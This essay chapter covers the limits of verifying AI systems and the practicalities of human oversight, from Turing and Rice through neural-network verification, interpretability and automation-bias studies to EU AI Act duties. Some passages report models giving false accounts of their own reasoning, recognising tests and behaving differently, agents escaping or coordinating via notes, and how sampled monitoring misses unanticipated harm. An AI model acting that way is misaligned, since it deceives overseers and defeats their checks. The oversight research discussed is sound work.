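A proof can cover every input without trying any of them. In the bank's formula, debt can only lower the total, 50 years in a job adds at most 0.50, and a credit score of 850 adds at most 0.34, so no applicant within those ranges can get a total above 1.54. This proof takes one line of arithmetic and would be just as certain for a trillion possible applicants. Before anyone had built an electronic computer, mathematicians had begun to work out whether people can find such proofs for more complicated programs.

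### The halting problem

Programmers would like a tool that takes any program, together with its input, and reports whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that has run for a year may stop tomorrow. In 1936 Turing proved that no such tool can exist. His argument, in modern terms, has three steps:

1. Suppose that someone has written the tool and called it H. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and always gives the right answer, either "stops" or "runs forever".
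2. Write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to find out what that program would do if it received its own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue will be wrong if an author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what is listed.

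Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no single program can answer it correctly in every case. People can still answer an undecidable question about programs for many particular programs, such as one that counts to ten.

People can read a short program in full and still not know what it will do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *busy beavers*, very simple machines that write marks on an endless tape. The champion of each size is the one that leaves the most marks before it stops. A machine with five states has only ten instructions. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 marks. To show that it was the champion, people had to prove that the remaining five-state machines never stop. About 40 of these were still unresolved when the paper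 was written, and an online collaboration completed the proof in 2024.

### From halting to harm

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what a program computes. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no tool can determine for every program whether it has the property. For example, no tool can determine for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as its length, or to whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly when they apply it to any non-trivial property of a machine, since the number of states is such a property and anyone can count them.

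Their own argument, which appeared in a journal in 2021, is about harm. Suppose a tool could decide whether any given program will harm people. Take a program T and an input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. run T on I, sealed off from the outside world;
2. carry out an act that harms people.

The new program reaches the harmful act only if T stops, so the tool's result for the new program would also show whether T stops on I. This works for every T and I, so the tool would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the tool cannot exist.

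The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to the apps on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without proof that no app will start a nuclear war, but they doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any person.

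The result also depends on a strict definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm *and* lets it run whenever it would not. Turing's theorem rules out a guard that always does both, but the proof doesn't cover a guard that can return "not sure" and block the program in that case. Such a guard could block any program that contains the harmful act, whether or not the program would ever carry it out. It would then block some harmless programs too, and the crudest guard of this kind blocks everything. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs a cautious guard would have to block in practice.

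Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricted programs, which engineers already verify for uses such as train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence meant to address problems like epidemics and poverty would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but no theorem supports this judgement about what people will want to build.

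The 2026 article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the halting problem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. No general method can settle every question about a system that can run any program, but that doesn't mean people can't predict what the system will do in a given job. Accountants, for example, rely on spreadsheets, which can also run arbitrary programs.

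### Restricting a system so that people can check it

Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility results. They argue that since nobody can check an arbitrary program, developers should build AI from parts with proven properties and, above all, make sure that it always stops.

A basic neural network already meets this condition. It always finishes because it has a fixed number of layers, each doing a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try each one and judge the output. The question is therefore decidable, although testing every input of even a few hundred bits would be impossible in practice. Every physical computer has limited memory, so in this sense questions about real machines are decidable too. Melo and colleagues point out that this is little help in practice, because a machine with one megabit of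 memory has 2 to the power of one million possible states.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each output before anyone sees it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one prepared in advance. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say the main practical difficulty is writing one that recognises bad outputs. Some companies already run filters that are themselves learned systems, but these come without a proof.

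Agents make the problem harder because they work in loops. Each step may finish and pass the judge's check, but the whole sequence may never end, or may do something the judge would have rejected. For example, reading a customer's file and sending an email are both ordinary steps, but together they may leak the file.

Melo and colleagues propose two ways to make an agent stop. One is a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. The other gives the agent an objective that gets worse with time:

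U = R − αeᵝᵗ

where R is the reward for what the agent has achieved, t is the time it has been running, and α and β set how quickly the penalty grows. If the reward is never more than 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per step, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after 46 steps, and going on is no longer worthwhile. But this works only if the agent pursues the objective it was meant to learn, and the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had learned a different one. The counter works regardless, because it is ordinary code outside the network.

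Melo and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that a system that always stops may still behave badly. Their argument shows that people can make the question answerable in principle, though answering it could still be difficult.

### What engineers proved about a collision-avoidance system

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) measured how much computation the answers can take. They studied prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. Its designers first used a table that listed the right advice for each situation, but it took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft hardware. They replaced it with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to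 a strong turn left or right.

Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this insufficient for the networks, because a fault could lie between the points tested in simulation. They wanted proofs that covered every point in a region.

Each network has 300 units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If engineers knew which of the two each unit would do, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a standard method called simplex could check quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of what the units do, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

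Katz and colleagues also proved that there is probably no shortcut that always works, because the problem is *NP-complete*. This label covers a large family of problems in which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody has found a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them, and half a century of searching has produced none. One member of the family, 3-SAT, asks whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which needs at least one of three things to be true. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes

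y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If at least one of the three q's is 1, the maximum is 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, the maximum is 1 and y is 0. So y is 1 exactly when the condition holds. The network adds up the y's, and the checker has to determine whether any input makes the total equal the number of conditions. Anyone who could always answer such questions about networks quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

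That applies to the worst cases, and the aircraft networks turned out to be easier. The researchers' program lets units break their rule temporarily while it searches for a solution, and tries both options for a unit only when the search gets stuck. After it had done this for about a tenth of the units, it often didn't need to for the rest.

The program proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing in total. The property held for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. For another property, the program found an input on which a network's output differed from that of the table it had replaced, and the designers planned to retrain that network.

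Katz and colleagues describe limits to these proofs. Their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results fall slightly short of mathematical certainty. It also checks only the advice, not whether aircraft that follow it will avoid each other. Later researchers have adapted the method to other kinds of network, including image-processing networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). But the largest MiMo model has nearly 80 million times as many parameters as one of the aircraft networks. Another obstacle is that nobody has a formula for "harmful advice", whereas engineers can define "another aircraft directly ahead" with a few inequalities.

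### What researchers can see inside a language model

Even when people can't prove what a model will do, they may be able to find out how it works. *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to find the parts of a model responsible for each task.

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at a time. These entries are called *features*, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, describes *circuits* in its essay *on optimism for interpretability* as combinations of features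 that carry out a procedure.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The researchers replaced some of the model's parts with more readable ones, then mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model answered a prompt. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". To check the map, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word. So the model was, in some sense, planning ahead, although it produces text one token at a time.

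The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, carrying the one. A model's description of its own method can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. This matters for attempts to monitor models by their written reasoning, which a later section covers.

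These are real explanations, and replacing Texas with California gave strong evidence for them because it changed the answer in the predicted way. But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The readable substitute did not reproduce everything the model did. The researchers also took as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point, so the maps do not explain why it drew on those. A prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours to analyse. At three hours each, a million prompts would take one analyst about 1,500 working years.

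The value of this work is disputed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions the common assumption that knowing how a model works internally would let people control it. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built from features were worse than a much simpler method at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on them. Goodfire's essay, by contrast, argues that engineers can make the most advanced systems understandable, though the company has a commercial interest in that being true.

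Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour without fully explaining it, as they did, with uneven results, for the misaligned models in the last section. They can now use interpretability methods to explain some outputs of some models, but they can't yet list what a model might do, which is the subject of premise 3.

### Horvitz and West's warning

In June 2026 *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their warning that people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, without having to understand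 every parameter, and they think even a partial understanding can expose risks early.

Horvitz and West's first concern is that AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in cycles that people may be unable to follow. This is already happening to a degree. When Xiaomi trained MiMo, other models built practice settings and graded some of the attempts. Horvitz and West propose that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting material for people to examine. But as the addition example shows, a model's explanation may be fluent but false, so people would need some way to check it.

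Horvitz and West also expect agents that communicate with one another to drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. They want researchers to study such groups and encourage forms of communication that people can follow. The evidence for this drift is thin so far. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where some agents stopped using English. In the Hugging Face break-in, which came a month after the editorial, the agents sent too many messages for METR's investigators to get through unaided, but the investigators could read them, so the incident does not confirm the prediction.

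The editorial's third trend is a forecast about what AI systems may learn about people. Agents that stay with someone for a long time could build up a detailed picture of that person's preferences and of "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging", while people understood the agents less and less. There is more evidence for a related worry, that models may recognise a test and give the answers evaluators hope for. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising artificial situations, and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Horvitz and West recommend adding tests that resemble real use more closely, which would help only if the model couldn't tell them from real use.

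They see a subtler danger in people losing interest in understanding AI. *AI's understanding of humans has begun to surpass humans' understanding of AI*, a Chinese newspaper report (Liu, 2026), explains that this is why they think monitoring the systems is not enough. They think people must also watch how the systems change their own goals and judgement, and stay willing to question them.

This editorial mostly argues about where current trends could lead, but its most useful idea is about what counts as enough understanding. Pettersen, who writes on practical philosophy, develops this idea into a list of questions that people should be able to answer about a system, including what information it uses, what its designers meant it to optimise, which groups appear in its data and who is responsible for harm. Nubank's network meets this standard fairly well because its researchers published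 its inputs, objective and tests, even though nobody can explain its individual scores. An agent that can use any tool on a company's network falls much further short, because even the list of relevant questions is open-ended.

### When a simple model would do

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many important decisions don't require opaque models. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she urged people to stop trying to explain opaque models for high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read instead. She wrote that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data, which means tables of meaningful facts such as age, income or number of convictions.

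One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system with secret workings that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, a one-sentence rule is about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. Defendants can check the facts used in their own cases, and critics can object to the use of age or sex.

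Rudin also gives a reason to expect such rules to exist. When many different models fit the same records almost equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The variety of models that makes training unpredictable therefore also gives designers a better chance of finding one they can read. She adds that an explanation added afterwards can't be fully faithful to an opaque model, because if it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

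In the contest to predict the lives of families, the best entries barely beat a four-input formula, which supports her view. Nubank's experience supports it only in part. The facts its analysts had chosen predicted well on their own, but adding raw transactions still helped, and even a small gain is worth a lot to a bank with millions of customers. A bank could still decide that being able to explain its refusals matters more.

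Rudin's argument is weaker for text, images and sound, where there is no short list of meaningful facts to start from. Nobody has written a readable rule that lets a computer hold a conversation or repair a program. In SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, a university newsletter article, the researcher Bryon Aragam argues that designers could make even the largest network interpretable from the start. If he is right, chatbots needn't be opaque either, but no developer has yet shown this with a leading model.

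### Medicines, chess programs and other people

The same newsletter quotes Amodei's remark that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The diabetes drug metformin seems to be a counterexample. Carter, a computational biologist, points out that millions of people have taken it over some 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. If patients can rely on such a drug, perhaps people can also rely on an AI system that nobody fully understands.

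The comparison holds best for a narrow system with a fixed job. Researchers can test a sepsis model on patients much as they would test a drug. The University of Michigan team did this and found that Epic's model missed two thirds of cases, without needing to know how the model worked. But metformin has advantages that most AI systems lack. As Carter notes, it came out of a long series of experiments, from herbal medicine to animal studies and clinical trials. The molecule has not changed since, so the old results still apply, whereas a company may replace its chatbot several times a year and each version needs new tests. A drug also can't recognise a clinical trial and act differently in it. And doctors prescribe metformin for a few conditions, while people give a general-purpose agent whatever task comes up.

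Carter's other example is chess, where players trust programs whose moves they often can't explain. They have good reason to, because anyone can see that the programs win. That is no reason to trust a system in work where results take years to appear or experts disagree about what a good result is. Carter fears that discoveries by AI scientists could be useless if people can't interpret them. He may overstate this a little, since doctors used metformin successfully without a full explanation of how it worked, although they could measure whether their patients' blood sugar fell.

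People also trust other people, such as surgeons, without knowing exactly how their brains work. Psychologists have found that people often give confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices, much as Claude did with its sum. So it would be unfair to demand a complete explanation from an AI system when no human expert could give one.

Trust between people doesn't rest on explanations alone, though. A patient knows roughly what a surgeon wants and what she would find unthinkable, because both are human. The surgeon has also trained for years under others who watched her work, and she can lose her licence. A learned system may be excellent at difficult tasks and then fail in a way no person would, so its skill at one task is weaker evidence of good sense at another than it would be in a person. If one surgeon has a dangerous habit, it harms only her own patients, and her colleagues may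 notice that her results are worse than theirs. But when more than 100 organisations ran the same version of the sepsis model, every copy had the same flaws, so comparing one hospital's copy with another's could not reveal them.

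## What human oversight requires, and how well people do it

Doctors who prescribe metformin can check its effects and stop the drug if it causes harm. According to Premise 4, people cannot always do the same with learned systems. The premise concerns *human oversight*, a person's ability to follow what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Oversight requires more than putting a person in front of a screen, but it doesn't require a complete understanding of the system.

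### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and work out what a person needs in order to do that. Suppose the bank from the loan example asks an officer to check the learned formula's refusals, including Ben's. She needs four things:

- *Causal power.* She must be able to change the outcome. If the bank ignores her objections, she is only an observer.
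- *Epistemic access.* She must know enough about the case, the formula's faults and her own options to recognise a bad refusal and put it right. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control.* She must be able to keep her attention on the work and carry out what she decides. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.
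- *Fitting intentions.* She must want to prevent wrongful refusals. If her bonus depends on how many files she closes, she has a reason not to look closely.

All four are matters of degree, and riskier systems require more of each. Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone who has the first three is morally responsible for how they carry out the oversight.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this account and divides the problem of knowledge into three questions: whether the information reaches the person, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board but seem to have misinterpreted it, and they let the test continue.

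### Approving, watching and auditing

A person can check a system's work before it takes effect, while it is happening, or afterwards. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains the usual terms for the first two. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for someone to approve each step. With a human *on the loop*, it runs while someone watches and can interrupt. Afterwards, an auditor can examine the record and have the system changed or withdrawn.

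Human approval can prevent harm altogether. In Wood and Rebera's example, security staff use an image-recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If engineers build the same system into a weapon that attacks targets by itself while out of radio range, nobody can correct the mistake.

But being in or on the loop does not guarantee that a person has control. Wood and Rebera point out that high-frequency trading is too fast for any trader to step in. According to California's complaint, OpenAI took two hours to step in after its monitoring detected the agent that escaped in September.

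Auditing comes too late for the cases in the record, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows. An officer who reads one refusal at a time can't tell whether the formula turns down one group of applicants more often than another, but an auditor with ten thousand refusals can. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial disparity in health-care software this way. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might watch for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining.

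### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people find it hard to supervise a machine that usually works. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers automated the work because they considered human operators unreliable, but they left the operators with the tasks they did not know how to automate, including the hardest cases.

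An operator needs practice to take over well when something goes wrong, but the machine now does the work that used to provide it. She has to step in suddenly, in unusual conditions, with skills she has hardly used. The rest of the time she must watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and psychologists have found that even motivated people can't do this well for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest spending on training.

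There is some evidence of such skill loss with AI. Gaube and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in about 22% of examinations, down from 28% before they had AI. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

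Bainbridge's operators had an advantage over many people who supervise AI, because a boiler's gauge shows whether the pressure is safe, while a chatbot's wrong answer may read as well as a right one.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted 50 breast X-rays into the standard categories that guide further care. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

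The table shows the share of images that the radiologists put in the correct category. The last column is a calculated average of the two rates for the 40 later images, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
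| Great | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have been right 70% of the time. By this calculation, only the most experienced group beat that rate, and only slightly. The other groups followed most of the wrong suggestions and disagreed with about a fifth of the right ones.

The experiment probably overstates the problem in hospitals, which would soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. It also had no comparison with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so some of the 12 images may have been harder to read than others.

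*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, did include that comparison. Nine doctors read 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm about a bulging blood vessel, the least experienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. The most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. This is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by an AI's errors, because there were only three doctors at each level of experience and the experts in the mammography experiment were affected.

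False reassurance may be worse than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at the cancers in those images. A hospital wants a second reader mainly to catch what the first one misses, but in these cases the AI's suggestion drew the radiologists' attention away from the cancer.

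People do not always defer to a machine. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a computer gave staff a risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

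As remedies, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can backfire, because people who have to write a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. They also discuss having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's, which seems to reduce the bias but makes people like the system less.

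### When people supervise an agent

A radiologist checks one suggestion about one image, while someone supervising an agent may have to check a whole piece of finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a hidden fault, such as an ignored requirement, but passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

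Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Human review helped, because the automatic checks had passed all 71 programs. But participants handed over the other 43 with the fault still in them, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether the work was sound would have revealed very little.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents did not help. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the fault. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

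The order of the tasks suggests that alertness fades quickly. When a hidden fault came straight after an obvious one, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. In their earlier interviews, one participant described a similar habit of checking an AI's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

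Skipping some checks can be sensible when an agent is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, because checking everything would waste time. But people who do this are relying on the agent's record, and a good record on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Professionals who know their own code and will have to repair it later might do better than the volunteers in these studies, or they might do worse because they have deadlines and no researcher is observing them.

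### How much one reviewer can catch

The experiments so far gave people time to look at every case. Suppose instead that an agent takes 2,000 actions a day in a company's systems and one reviewer checks the record. At one action a minute for eight hours, with no breaks, she gets through 480. Suppose she recognises 80% of the harmful actions she looks at. If she picks actions at random, the share of all harmful actions that she catches is

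(480 ÷ 2,000) × 0.80 = 0.192

or about 19%. If ten of the day's actions are harmful, she catches about two and misses eight. Perfect judgement would raise the share only to 24%. If she slowed down to ten minutes per action to get that perfect judgement, she would check 48 actions and catch 2.4% of the harmful ones.

She can do much better by choosing what to check. Suppose a simple rule picks out the 400 actions that delete files, move money or send data outside the company, and these include 70% of the harmful ones. She checks all 400, then uses her last 80 checks on a random sample of the other 1,600, which is 5% of them. She now catches

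0.80 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.572

or about 57%, three times as many for the same effort.

This gain depends on how well the company has guessed what harm will look like. If the 400 actions include only 20% of the harmful ones, she is back to catching 19%. If they include none, because nobody considered that form of harm, she catches 4%, far less than by picking at random. A rule about files, money and outgoing data might not have flagged agents that left one another notes. Random checks catch few harmful actions, but they don't depend on anyone's guess about what harm will look like, so it makes sense to keep some.

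The 80% is also optimistic. If ten actions in 2,000 are harmful, she will see two or three of them in a day of 480 checks and find nothing wrong in the rest. Bainbridge would expect her attention to suffer.

The calculation also leaves out the delay between an action and its review. The reviewer may discover at four o'clock that the agent emailed a customer's file to a stranger at nine. She could prevent this if she had to approve every action in advance, but the agent could then take only 480 actions a day, and the company would lose three quarters of the agent's work.

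### Code written faster than people can review it

Software companies already face this choice. Developers submit changes to a program as *pull requests*, which colleagues traditionally read and approve before adding them to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

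The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment, which suggests a closer reading, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

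So for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end of the period. If the percentages apply to the same two dates, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. People did more reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the assumption that reducing human review quickly makes software worse. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught few problems, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. But He and colleagues caution that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied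 its AI label more often to safer changes. They also describe the company as a near-ideal setting, with no limit on spending for AI tools, so others may see smaller gains in output.

Evidence from code review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active developers may account for it. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up than other developers. The same paper describes a company, StrongDM, that instructs its agents that people must not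 review the code.

### Oversight as a legal duty

A company outside certain regulated fields may make that choice for its own software. European Union law will not allow it for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which include those that score people for credit or select them for jobs. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

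- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank in the EU would therefore fail to meet its duty if the loan officer could see Ben's refusal on a screen but had no power to overturn it.

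Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of the Act with their four conditions. The text covers power and knowledge fairly well but has little on motives. It also mentions the system's output but not its input, and an officer can't judge Ben's score without knowing that his income figure is out of date. They also find the Act's list of requirements uneven, since a stop button is very specific while a proper understanding of limitations is vague. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

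The duty to stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that passing the checks did not prove the code was correct, and they still missed most of the hidden faults. Making reviewers aware of the bias costs a provider almost nothing, while giving them more time per case or hiring more of them would be expensive.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

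### A safeguard or someone to blame

Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that a person makes the final decision. When a decision turns out badly, that person takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that sold it.

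Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

The mammography results support Green's first objection, at least for less experienced readers. The results for the hotline staff and for the people who fixed 28 hidden faults are evidence against a general claim that human review is useless. Green's second objection could still hold, because it requires only that review be worse than the public believes.

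Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should ask whether oversight meets the conditions for being effective before dismissing it. On their account, a reviewer without power, knowledge and self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, whatever her job title. Suppose one loan officer must sign off 480 refusals a day, sees only the scores, and needs her manager's permission to object. Another reviews 40 files a day, with about 12 minutes for each, and has the full application and the authority to approve a loan. If both let a wrongful refusal through, the second officer may deserve some of the blame, but the bank that designed the first officer's job is to blame for her mistake.

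A bank could find out which kind of officer it has by adding a few refusals it knows are wrong to her files and counting how many she catches. If she catches few, more time or training may help. If neither does, her signature is no safeguard. The obstacle is mostly cost. Cutting an officer's load from 480 files to 40 means employing twelve officers instead of one, and much of the attraction of automation is that it saves such salaries. The company that He and colleagues studied was under pressure to produce more, and it let the share of human review fall.

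Green would require government agencies to show evidence, before using a system, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it as intended. This is compatible with Sterz and colleagues' view, since a well-designed oversight job could pass such a test. Article 14 is less strict because it requires effective oversight but does not expressly require a provider to test whether people can find the system's mistakes.

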